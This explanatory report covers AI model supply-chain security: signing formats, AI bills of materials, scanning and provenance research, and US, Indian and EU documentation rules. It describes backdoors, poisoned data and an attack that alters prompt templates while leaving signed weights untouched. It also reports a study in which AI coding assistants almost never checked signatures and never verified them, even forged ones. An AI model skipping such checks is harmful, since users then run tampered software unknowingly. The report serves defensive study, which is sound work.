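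IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, a web page about the company's Granite models, says that the models carry cryptographic signatures, that they undergo red teaming (simulated attacks), and that the system IBM uses to manage them has an ISO 42001 certificate. The page gives commands for verifying the signatures, so a customer can check them in a few minutes. It names the framework used for red teaming but gives no success rates.

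### How a supplier signs a model

In the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, the supplier signs a manifest, which is a list of file hashes. The manifest can cover the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the file that defines how to split text into pieces). The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The recipient has to compare the hashes and check that the signature belongs to the expected supplier.

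The format also has an optional section for annotations. Maruseac and colleagues expect later versions to include details such as the training data sources and the hardware used.

Suppliers can sign with an ordinary private key, but an attacker who steals it can sign malicious models in the supplier's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk. The supplier logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signing. The recipient depends on both the login system and Sigstore. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw that could let an attacker use one stolen login token to gain permanent signing access.

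The timing of the signature also matters. If Marlow signs its weights only at upload, an insider could alter them beforehand, and the signature would be valid for the altered version. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as soon as possible after training and checking the signature again just before loading the model into memory.

### Adoption

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits (changes to a repository) in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders also had trouble checking those signatures. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own "verified" label.

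Some large companies now sign their models:

- NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.
- IBM signs its Granite language models. It still calls signing an experimental feature, although its instructions already cover version 5.0 of Granite.
- Red Hat gives customers instructions for verifying a signed package that contains a Granite model.
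- Google tried out automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype, which OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, the site signs each upload under the uploader's identity.

These are the organisations' own accounts of their own products, so they don't show how common signing is elsewhere.

A signature also has to come from the right party. NVIDIA's catalogue includes Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, but customers verify it with NVIDIA's certificate. This proves that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match Meta's originals.

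*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes another weakness of automatic signing for ordinary software. If an attacker uploads a release with a stolen login token, the registry signs it as it would a genuine release. A model hub that signed every upload would have the same problem.

Far fewer people seem to check signatures than could. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says its software automatically checks downloaded files for errors, but customers must verify the signature separately by running several commands. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that suppliers sign models, but the organisations that download and run them still enforce signature checks manually. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) also reports little checking by six AI models that were given the chance to look at signatures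 and similar evidence for research software. The models opened the evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and never verified it, even when it was forged.

### Files the signature doesn't cover

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes the templates wrapped around a user's text but not the signed weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it whenever the model runs would prevent this attack, but suppliers on open model hubs rarely do so.

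Compressed models leave a bigger gap in what signatures cover. Many people run a quantised version of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the original supplier often makes this version. The compressed files have different hashes, so Marlow's signature on the original weights wouldn't cover them. The person who compressed the model could sign the new files, but that signature wouldn't show that they came from Marlow's weights.

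One way to verify a compressed model is for someone else to repeat the compression and check whether the files match. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. The source material was available for 148 of them, but no repository recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler and its settings. Small differences in that environment can change the output. GGUF, the usual file format, has no field for recording it.

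The missing information was often recoverable. Liu and Tsai worked out the settings for four repositories and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. Reproducing a file is strong evidence that a step took place, because nobody has to trust the person who did it. This approach is far less practical for training, since repeating a large training run could cost about as much as the original. It also can't reveal problems in the original weights, because an honest compression of malicious weights would pass the check.

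### AIRS: scanning the model

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, in which software tests a model and writes the results into the record. The researchers developed AIRS at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory through three pilot studies, after becoming dissatisfied with a conventional AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

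The first pilot, called Smurf, produced a detailed AIBOM with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. It showed that a complete record didn't necessarily help anyone understand the model's security. Many entries also depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the record by hand took too much work to be practical at scale.

The second pilot, OPAL, applied the AIBOM to the laboratory's internal AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publishers had never released. The team recommended limiting the fields to verifiable information and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. It also suggested separate questions for developers and for the organisations that run a model. Separate questions would suit the bank's help-desk product, because the laboratory that trained the base model can't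 answer questions about the vendor's filters.

AIRS was the third pilot. It starts from 22 threats that the team adapted from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. These include poisoned training data, altered weights, malicious code that runs when a program loads the model, and backdoors (hidden triggers that make the model misbehave). The schema has 41 fields, each marked "must", "should" or "may".

| Category | Must | Should | May | Examples |
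| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and release integrity | 5 | 5 | 0 | Name, licence, file hashes, signature |
| Packaging and file safety | 3 | 6 | 1 | Permitted file types, results of loading checks |
| Structure and add-ons | 0 | 8 | 0 | Base model, compression, checksums for parts of the weights |
| Tests on the running model | 0 | 3 | 5 | Backdoor tests, jailbreak tests |
| Evaluation and disclosure | 0 | 3 | 2 | Benchmarks, training data cutoff |

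All eight "must" fields concern the model's identity or the safety of its files, so a record could contain all of them without any test of how the model behaves. A signature is only a "should" field, and the results of jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to make a model break its own rules, are only a "may" field.

AIRS has no field for adversarial training or for an input filter like Marlow's. By design, it covers only threats that a program can check from the model's files and from short runs in isolation. This limit makes the evidence much more reliable, but it excludes the hosted service and therefore prompt injection through outside tools.

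#### Tests on gpt-oss-20b

The team tried AIRS on a compressed copy of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. The checks on the files worked as intended:

| File | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A normal weight file | Loaded, because its hash matched |
| A file in a format that can run hidden code | Blocked |
| A weight file with one altered byte | Blocked, because its hash didn't match |

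These results show that a control works, which a statement in an AIBOM cannot do. But the control is the scanner's loading policy, not a defence built into gpt-oss-20b, and the test used only one example of each problem.

The team also ran a contamination probe, which estimates whether particular texts were in a model's training data and could help find poisoned data. The probe relies on models usually predicting text better after training on it. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a contaminated item above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe's AUC was 0.646 on contaminated items and 0.512 in a control run.

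With only 30 items, that difference could easily be due to chance. The test was also noisy. At a setting that should wrongly flag 5% of clean items, the probe flagged half of the contaminated ones. In the control run, where there was presumably nothing to find, it should have flagged about 5% of the corresponding items but flagged 26.7%. A test on another model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, also separated the two groups poorly. Nathanson and colleagues call the probes informative but not definitive, and recommend using them to decide what to investigate, not whether to accept a model.

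#### Gaps in SPDX and CycloneDX

Nathanson and colleagues compared 26 of their fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and found counterparts for nine in SPDX and seven in CycloneDX. Neither format had a counterpart for the rules on which file types are safe to load, the results of loading checks, or the tests on the running model.

The comparison is somewhat too harsh. It leaves out file hashes for SPDX and performance metrics for CycloneDX, although both formats can record them. CycloneDX declarations can also link a claim to a test report as evidence. But the comparison correctly shows that neither format specifically calls for these results, so a supplier could fill in every AI field and still leave them all out.

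### AIBoMGen: an outside observer of training

AIRS examines a finished model, so it can't show what happened during training. In AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University and the research institute imec, the platform that trains the model also writes its AIBOM. The platform is meant to act as a neutral third party, so that customers don't have to rely on the developer's account (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, *AIBoMGen*, 2026).

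A developer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings. The platform runs the training in an isolated container and records the inputs, the software environment, and outputs such as the trained model and its logs. It then computes a SHA-256 hash of each file and uses the in-toto framework to put the hashes in a signed record of the training step. Finally, it produces and signs an AIBOM in CycloneDX format.

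A customer can send the AIBOM back to the platform to verify the signatures, or upload a single file to see whether it matches the recorded hash.

According to its abstract, AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts", but the paper doesn't report how many changes the researchers tried or how many the platform caught. Its security evaluation is an analysis of possible attacks and the measures against them. The claim is plausible because hashing should detect a changed file, but attacks on the platform itself would be a harder test.

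Generating the AIBOM took about 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Larger files take longer to hash. If Marlow-8B has eight billion weights stored in two bytes each, it takes up about 16 GB, and hashing it would probably take seconds or minutes, which is negligible compared with its training time.

The greater drawback is that developers can't run their own code, because it could falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression tasks in the TensorFlow software framework, so Marlow couldn't use it to train a language model. If the operators added an approved procedure for adversarial training, the AIBOM could show that a developer had used it.

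#### Whom the customer still has to trust

The customer has to trust whoever runs the platform. A single key signs all the records, so the operator, or anyone who steals the key, could sign a false one. The customer also relies on an outside login service and on the container to keep attackers out. If Marlow ran the platform itself, its records would be little better than an ordinary signed statement from Marlow. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

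Trusting the operator doesn't protect against bad inputs. The platform checks that a dataset has the right structure, but a poisoned dataset in a valid format passes. The AIBOM would then record the training accurately, even though the model was compromised.

### Atlas and TAIBOM

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reduces the need to trust the operator by running training in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to interfere with. The processor can sign a statement of which software is running there. Atlas adds these statements to a log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Each entry contains hashes of the records for earlier steps, so a customer could trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model and data.

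In preliminary tests with two small language-processing models, Atlas added less than 8% to the training time. The main technical gap is the still-limited support for verifying graphics processors, which developers use to train most large models. The customer also has to trust the hardware, the operator of the log and whoever checks the records. The researchers work for Intel, which makes the protected processors used in the prototype. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such hardware adds cost, ties users to a supplier and has a history of side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. Atlas treats side-channel attacks as out of scope.

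In TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), a framework from Safronov and colleagues, organisations sign statements about the datasets, code, settings and weights they supply. Links between the statements show which components went into which system. The framework needs no special training platform or hardware. The links would be particularly useful for the vulnerability in Marlow's loading library, because a customer could follow them from the library to every system that uses it, including products further down the supply chain.

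Safronov and colleagues also present TAIBOM as a way to detect poisoned data, but a hash reveals only changes made after the owner signs the dataset. If the poisoned examples were already there, the hash will match. The framework has no procedure yet for withdrawing signed statements when a component turns out to be compromised. Unlike the other three papers, the TAIBOM paper reports no measurements, only a comparison with existing formats on four tasks.

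### Provenance does not show resistance to attack

Suppose Marlow trained its model on an independent platform with protected hardware, signed every file and published the complete record. The record would show a customer exactly which data, code and settings produced the weights, but not whether the model fails 30 or 300 of 500 injection attempts.

Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure", and Atlas does not cover attacks by people who use the finished model.

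Good provenance records are still valuable for security. If somebody discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the records show which models need testing or replacing. They also show whether a test result applies to the files a customer has. But they don't show whether a model resists prompt injection, because testing that requires attacking the model.

### What Marlow could prove

The three kinds of proof apply to the six facts about Marlow-8B as follows.

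| | Fact | Who said it | A step took place | A control works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hash and signature | Built into the signature | A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed these files | Alter a copy and see whether verification fails |
| 2 | Encrypted storage, access by role | Signed statement | An outside auditor inspects Marlow's systems | Testers try to reach the weights without permission |
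| 3 | Adversarial training | Signed statement | A record from an independent platform or protected hardware | Run the same attacks on the model before and after the training |
| 4 | Prompt-injection filter | Signed statement | Protected hardware reports which software the service runs | Run the same attacks with the filter on and off |
| 5 | 30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded | Signed test report | An outside tester keeps signed logs of all 500 attempts | The result is evidence about the tested setup, and others can repeat the test |
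| 6 | Unpatched vulnerability | Signed VEX statement | A scanner finds the affected version | Not a control, though a tester could try to exploit the flaw |

Marlow could provide everything in the "who said it" column almost immediately, because it only has to sign statements it already makes. The signatures would help a customer if Marlow later changed the 6% to 2% without running a new test, but not if Marlow had chosen 500 easy attacks.

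The other columns take more work and often require someone outside Marlow. Customers would have the most trouble checking that the storage is encrypted, because Marlow is unlikely to let each of them attack its servers.

A customer can test the downloaded model without Marlow's help. The bank could run its own injection attempts on the weights and measure how often they succeed, regardless of what the AIBOM records about adversarial training. It couldn't tell how much of the model's resistance came from that training unless Marlow also released the earlier version of the weights, but the success rate matters more than the cause for choosing a product. If the bank buys a product built on Marlow-8B, it should test the finished product, because the vendor may have fine-tuned the model or added a filter.

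## Government guidance and purchasing in the United States and India

Testing a model doesn't show a buyer how the supplier stores the weights or what the supplier's own testers found. Governments can ask for that information as regulators or as large customers. The US government has no general rule requiring suppliers to document a model's security, and in January 2026 it dropped a related requirement for ordinary software. India's cybersecurity agency asks for more, but its document uses both the word "must" and the heading "Recommendations".

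### The July 2026 SBOM minimum elements

On 29 July 2026, CISA and its 17 partners, including India's agency, replaced the US government's 2021 list of minimum elements for SBOMs. The new list covers AI software but adds no fields for it. CISA suggests that the contents of model cards and "data cards" might be useful additions, and refers readers to the G7 list for AI. It says the elements refine how organisations should write and request SBOMs and are not new requirements.

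An SBOM for the bank's help-desk product could follow the whole list and name every library but leave out the model's weights. CISA lets authors exclude files that aren't code, and both CISA and the G7 word their hash fields for "executable" files. Authors may include other files that matter for security, and a careful author would probably list the weights.

The documentation could also omit the base model. CISA wants exactly one producer named for each component, whereas the G7 list allows several for a model. For the fine-tuned model in the bank's product, the producer would presumably be the firm that fine-tuned it, so the laboratory would appear only if the author listed the base model as a separate component. The author could reasonably leave it out, because CISA defines a dependency as something that another component needs to operate, and a fine-tuned model can usually run without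 a separate copy of its base model.

The elements work much better for the vulnerable library that loads Marlow-8B. CISA expects an SBOM to include every component, even the dependencies of dependencies. If someone reports a new vulnerability in a library the SBOM doesn't list, the recipient should be able to conclude that the product is unaffected. The recipient can't conclude that an unlisted defence is absent, because the elements have no field for defences. A product with a prompt-injection filter and one without could have equally complete SBOMs.

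### Unknown or withheld

CISA says that an SBOM author who leaves out information that a field calls for should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. This rule would be very useful in an AIBOM. The 2021 list had an element called "known unknowns", which organisations found ambiguous. CISA now also wants authors to have a process for answering questions about security information they have removed. Recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data about a component.

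Strictly, the rule covers only the 17 fields, so Marlow could follow it without mentioning its filter. But a supplier or buyer can apply the same rule to an AIBOM, and the right label then depends on who writes the record.

| Missing information | If Marlow writes the AIBOM | If the help-desk vendor writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which injection attacks the testers used | Withheld, if Marlow fears helping attackers | Unknown, unless Marlow told the vendor |
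| Whether the filter was on during the test | Unknown, if the testers didn't write it down | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Which security certificates Marlow holds | Not missing, because Marlow can write "none" | Unknown, unless the vendor asked |

"Unknown" means only that the author doesn't know; someone else might. If the vendor marks the attacks as unknown, the bank can still ask Marlow. If Marlow doesn't know whether the filter was running, only a new test will help. The third row removes the ambiguity of a blank certificate entry in the G7 list.

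A weakness of the rule is that suppliers have some incentive to write "unknown" for data they are withholding, because recipients may hold the withholding against them. An outsider would have trouble proving that the supplier did know. But CISA points out that the labels can reveal something about the author as well as the software, and a supplier that claimed not to know how it had tested its own model would look careless.

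The rule is also easy to follow. Marlow would only have to admit that it had left something out, without running a new test or publishing its attack prompts.

### Federal purchasing after January 2026

The US government buys enough to change what suppliers document. In 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-22-18. It required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers before using certain third-party software. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), producers made the statement on a common form that CISA developed.

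The form covered secure development practices, so Marlow could have signed it truthfully without telling an agency that its model failed 30 of 500 injection attempts or that the filter doesn't come with the weights.

The government withdrew the requirement in stages. The Biden administration had ordered officials to add the collection of the forms to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The Trump administration began by retracting that order, which many in the industry took as a sign that the administration disliked the attestation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

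On 23 January 2026, OMB's director ended the requirement by rescinding M-22-18 and a companion memorandum, M-23-16, in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He criticised the old policy for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", and argued that it distracted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and did not address insecure hardware.

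Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and develop assurance policies that fit their risks. How they get information from suppliers is now largely up to them. OMB lists several options:

- An agency may keep using the attestation form.
- It may write a contract that obliges the producer to supply a current SBOM on request.
- It can consult other guidance, including the secure development framework from the standards agency NIST, and the August 2025 draft of CISA's minimum elements.

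Vought's guidance doesn't mention AI. An agency can still ask for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) or details of a model's defences, but it has to write the contract term itself.

According to a footnote, an agency that asks for SBOMs from a cloud platform should specify in the contract an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", meaning the software actually running. This could reveal more about Marlow's defences than the main text would. Marlow's filter is a separate program on its hosted service, so a complete SBOM should list it by name and version. The agency would then know that the filter is there, though it might not recognise a program with an obscure name. It wouldn't know which attacks the filter stops.

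OMB's criticism of the attestation form is partly right, and it would apply equally to a mandatory "security controls" field, which Marlow could have satisfied by writing "encryption, access controls". But leaving the choice to each agency means that an agency that never asks for an SBOM won't get one.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order does not require suppliers to document a model's components or defences.

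The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. The order states that this part creates no authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

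The process is meant to measure a model's cybersecurity capabilities, not its resistance to attack. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a buyer might never see them. Marlow-8B is probably too small to qualify for the process.

Marlow might benefit more from another part of the order. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from the AI industry, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse could speed up a repair for the flaw in Marlow's loading library, but it wouldn't oblige Marlow to disclose that its product uses the library.

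### The 2026 defence act

Congress came closer to requiring AIBOMs in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. In June 2025, a House subcommittee published its part of the fiscal year 2026 bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act*. The draft would have extended any Department of Defense rule about SBOMs, "to the extent practicable", to AI systems that the department used, developed or bought, and would have given the department 180 days to revise its regulations.

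The bill became law on 18 December 2025 without that part. The omission probably affected the tracing of components more than the disclosure of controls, because the draft defined an AI software bill of materials as a record of each component, library and dependency in an application. Under that definition, Marlow could have listed its loading library without disclosing any security controls.

The final act has two sections on AI security. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems. The policy must address threats including model tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks, as well as standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A buyer would want an AIBOM to cover similar subjects, but the section places the duty on the department and doesn't mention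 a bill of materials.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as poisoned data, tampering and theft. The covered technology expressly includes model weights, training data, source code and the software used to evaluate a model's trustworthiness. The department must then amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

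This duty to have controls differs from a duty to disclose them. A contractor might have to restrict access to a model's weights and satisfy the department that it had done so, while its other customers learned nothing. Congress left the department to decide whether to collect the evidence in an AIBOM.

The duty also applies only to the department's own contractors. Suppose a contractor downloads Marlow-8B and hosts it for the department. The contractor has to follow the framework, but Marlow doesn't unless it has a defence contract or other agreement of its own. The contractor could protect its copy of the weights and still have no way to find out how Marlow tested them.

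Congress required the framework to be proportionate to the risk. The department must weigh the security benefits against the effect of slowing AI development, so requirements may be much lighter for a help-desk model than for a system that a foreign government would want to steal. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) revived the idea of a mandatory record by proposing to make an AI bill of materials with security controls a condition of defence contracts.

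### CERT-In's elements for an AIBOM

India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, published a list of AIBOM elements on 9 July 2025, ten months before the G7 agencies published theirs. The list is one chapter of CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM* (2025), which also covers inventories of ordinary software, cryptography and hardware. CERT-In wrote the guidelines mainly for government, the public sector, essential services, and companies that export software or provide software services. The guidelines address buyers, developers and the integrators who combine other firms' products.

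The chapter has 19 elements, three of which are specifically about security:

| Element | What the supplier reports |
| --- | --- |
| Security Requirements | How encryption and access control protect the model's data and users' information |
| Vulnerabilities | Known weaknesses in the components, with severity ratings and references to advisories or public identifiers |
| Attestations | A digital signature for the model or the AIBOM |

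The name "Security Requirements" is confusing because it sounds like a list of things the customer has to do, while the definition describes protections that the system uses. The definition is also much narrower than the G7's "security controls", since it names only two kinds of control, encryption and access. This makes it easier for suppliers to fill in consistently, although one could still name an algorithm and another could write only "encrypted".

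The narrow definition leaves out controls specific to AI, such as adversarial training and input filters, which are neither encryption nor access control. Marlow might describe both under "ML Models and Algorithms", which covers how a system handles input and how it learns. It could also warn under "Out of Scope Usage" against using the downloaded model without adding a filter. A buyer would not naturally look for a defence in either place.

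CERT-In wants the vulnerability element to include severity ratings, whereas the G7 version holds only a link. It also recommends that suppliers to government and public bodies write a VEX statement after someone discovers a vulnerability in a model. For Marlow's library, a customer would therefore learn how severe the flaw is and what to do until a patch arrives.

For "attestations", CERT-In asks for a signature on the model or on the AIBOM, whereas an American producer used the US form to attest to its development practices. Marlow could satisfy CERT-In's element by signing only the AIBOM. That might not protect the weights, because CERT-In's AIBOM chapter has no element for their hash.

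Marlow's six facts fit the American and Indian lists as follows.

| | Fact | CISA's 17 SBOM fields | CERT-In's 19 AIBOM elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hash and signature on the weights | Hash fields, if the author lists the weights; no field for the model's signature | Attestations for the signature; no element for the hash |
| 2 | Encrypted storage, access by role | No field | Security Requirements |
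| 3 | Adversarial training | No field | Perhaps ML Models and Algorithms |
| 4 | Prompt-injection filter | No field, though an SBOM of the hosted service could list the program | Perhaps ML Models and Algorithms |
| 5 | 30 of 500 injection attempts succeeded | No field | Model Performance Metrics, although all the examples concern accuracy |
| 6 | Unpatched vulnerability in the loading library | Names the library; the flaw belongs in a separate advisory | Software Dependencies and Vulnerabilities |

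CERT-In recommends writing the AIBOM in SPDX or CycloneDX, but neither SPDX's AI profile nor the CycloneDX model card has a field for "Security Requirements". Two suppliers could therefore follow CERT-In's advice and record the same information in different places, and a buyer's software couldn't match the entries.

### "Must" under the heading "Recommendations"

CERT-In uses stronger language than the G7 agencies or CISA. Suppliers of AI to government, public-sector and essential-service organisations "must" provide an AIBOM, and those organisations "must" keep one for every AI system they use, buy or develop. For government and public-sector customers, the AIBOM must also include the elements in CERT-In's list. CERT-In uses "should" elsewhere, for example when advising organisations to include AIBOM requirements in their AI purchases.

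All of these sentences appear in a list of recommendations, and the AIBOM chapter sets no penalty for ignoring them. In its introduction, CERT-In encourages organisations to make SBOMs a mandatory part of their purchasing, which suggests that it expects buyers to create the obligation. The AIBOM elements are therefore best read as strong guidance until a contract or another rule adopts them. A supplier that wants to sell to an Indian ministry would still be unwise to ignore the word "must".

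Suppliers to essential services, such as power companies, must provide an AIBOM, but the sentence about including all the elements mentions only government and the public sector. Under a literal reading, a supplier could give a power company an AIBOM without the three security elements.

CERT-In recommends encrypting AIBOM data and limiting access to it, because it may contain sensitive information about the model. Marlow should therefore find it easier to disclose its access controls to a ministry than to publish them. But CERT-In also suggests, as a best practice, including scripts, configuration settings and even model weights in the AIBOM to help others reproduce results. A company that sells only hosted access would be unlikely to include its weights.

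CERT-In also wants buyers to develop an internal AIBOM from the supplier's version, combine it with VEX statements and audit the process regularly. The internal copy would be a sensible place for the bank to add its own attack results, particularly if they differed from Marlow's.

In CERT-In's example for ordinary software, an integrator called TechGenius builds an application for a government body. Two of its component suppliers have no SBOM, so TechGenius writes the missing records itself. It can do this for a database because a tool can usually identify the name, version and libraries. With an AI model, TechGenius couldn't tell from the files how the supplier controlled access to the training data. The AIBOM chapter doesn't explain how to mark such a gap. CERT-In later co-wrote the rule on unknown and withheld information, but that rule is for the SBOM elements.

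### How Indian regulators make SBOM guidance binding

A sector regulator can make guidance mandatory for every company it supervises. For example, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued a cybersecurity framework in August 2024. Deloitte's *Point of view on Consolidated Cyber Security and Cyber Resilience Framework (CSCRF)* (2024) explains that regulated companies must comply with the framework's standards and mandatory guidelines.

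According to the security company CyberNX's blog, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, has no SBOM field list of its own and directs the companies it regulates to CERT-In's guidelines, which have 21 fields, while SEBI requires its own minimum set of nine. KPMG's *SBOM in India's regulatory landscape* (2025) lists a November 2024 RBI advisory on the CERT-In guidelines, along with a draft rule from the electricity authority.

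SEBI's nine fields stay the same until SEBI changes them, but a rule that refers to another agency's document can expand when that agency publishes a new version, if the regulator meant to include later versions.

Neither the SEBI framework nor the RBI advisory clearly makes an AIBOM compulsory. SEBI issued its framework eleven months before CERT-In's AIBOM chapter, and the RBI issued its advisory eight months before it, so neither regulator could have had the chapter's 19 elements in mind. A bank could read the RBI's instruction as covering only the SBOM guidelines that existed in 2024, or as covering whatever CERT-In publishes under that title. A cautious bank would ask the RBI before relying on the narrower reading.

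If the bank with the help-desk product were in India, it would therefore have much firmer grounds to demand the loading library's name and version than to ask about the prompt-injection filter.

### Contracts and sector rules compared

Both routes can make an optional field compulsory, but they put the duty on different companies.

| | Purchase contract | Sector regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the duty | The supplier that signs | The regulated company, which then has to ask its suppliers |
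| Who chooses the fields | The buyer, as far as the supplier agrees | The regulator |
| Which products it covers | Those in the contract | Those that the rule covers, across a whole industry |
| Who checks the answers | The buyer | The regulated company, and possibly the regulator |

A contract can be far more specific. The bank could ask its vendor for something like this:

For each security control, the documentation should state what it protects, where it runs and whether it is included in the product supplied. It should also give the result and conditions of the most recent test. If any of this information is missing, the documentation should say whether it is unknown or withheld.

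This clause would get the bank information about Marlow's filter that simply citing the G7 or CERT-In elements might not. The bank could also change the clause for its next purchase without waiting for a regulator to revise its rules. But the bank needs to know what to ask and must be important enough to the vendor for the vendor to agree. A small broker might not be able to persuade a large AI supplier.

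Sector regulation strengthens buyers' bargaining power. If every broker needs the same nine fields, a supplier that wants to sell to brokers has good reason to prepare them once. Standard fields also make answers easier to compare. But regulators tend to choose fields that suit many products, and their lists can fall behind the technology. The fields that SEBI and the RBI adopted in 2024, for example, were for software in general.

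Regulation still depends on contracts. SEBI can penalise a broker for a missing record, but the broker usually has to get the information from a supplier that SEBI doesn't supervise. Each company has to pass the request up the chain. For example, a bank asks its help-desk vendor, which asks the firm that fine-tuned the model, which asks the laboratory that developed it.

The chain of disclosure can break when a firm downloads a model for free. A firm that gets Marlow-8B from a public site usually has no purchase contract that lets it demand test results. It can ask for them, test the model itself, or write "unknown" in its own AIBOM and let the bank decide whether that is acceptable.

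## European Union law

A firm that downloads Marlow-8B without a contract can't oblige Marlow to hand over its test results. European Union law partly addresses this by requiring some suppliers to document security information whether or not a customer asks. It doesn't require an AIBOM, and most of the information goes to authorities or business customers rather than the public.

The most relevant laws are the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the AI Act, a "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products in general. The G7 agencies acknowledged that laws like these might already cover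 some of their elements.

| Record | Who writes it | Who receives it | What may stay confidential | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | The system's provider | National authorities, and an outside assessor if there is one | The whole file | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Instructions for a high-risk system | The system's provider | Deployers, and often the public | Anything beyond the required contents | The same dates |
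| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | The whole file | 2 August 2025 |
| Information for firms that build on the model | The model's provider | Those firms | Trade secrets | 2 August 2025 |
| Test and incident records for the most powerful models | The model's provider | The AI Office, and sometimes national authorities | Most of it | 2 August 2025 |
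| Technical documentation of a digital product, including an SBOM | The manufacturer | Market surveillance authorities, on request | The whole file | 11 December 2027 |

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. Most of these rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. The regulation didn't change the dates for general-purpose models or for the Cyber Resilience Act.

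Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit before then can keep selling the same type and model without writing the documentation. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

### High-risk systems

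A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The bank's help-desk assistant probably meets neither condition. A system that assessed loan applicants would be high-risk, because Annex III lists credit scoring.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't named, but it seems to fall under the general duty to resist outside interference.

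The article requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but doesn't specify how much resistance is enough, so it is unclear whether a model that fails 30 of 500 injection attempts would pass. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding one for general-purpose models.

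#### What goes in the file

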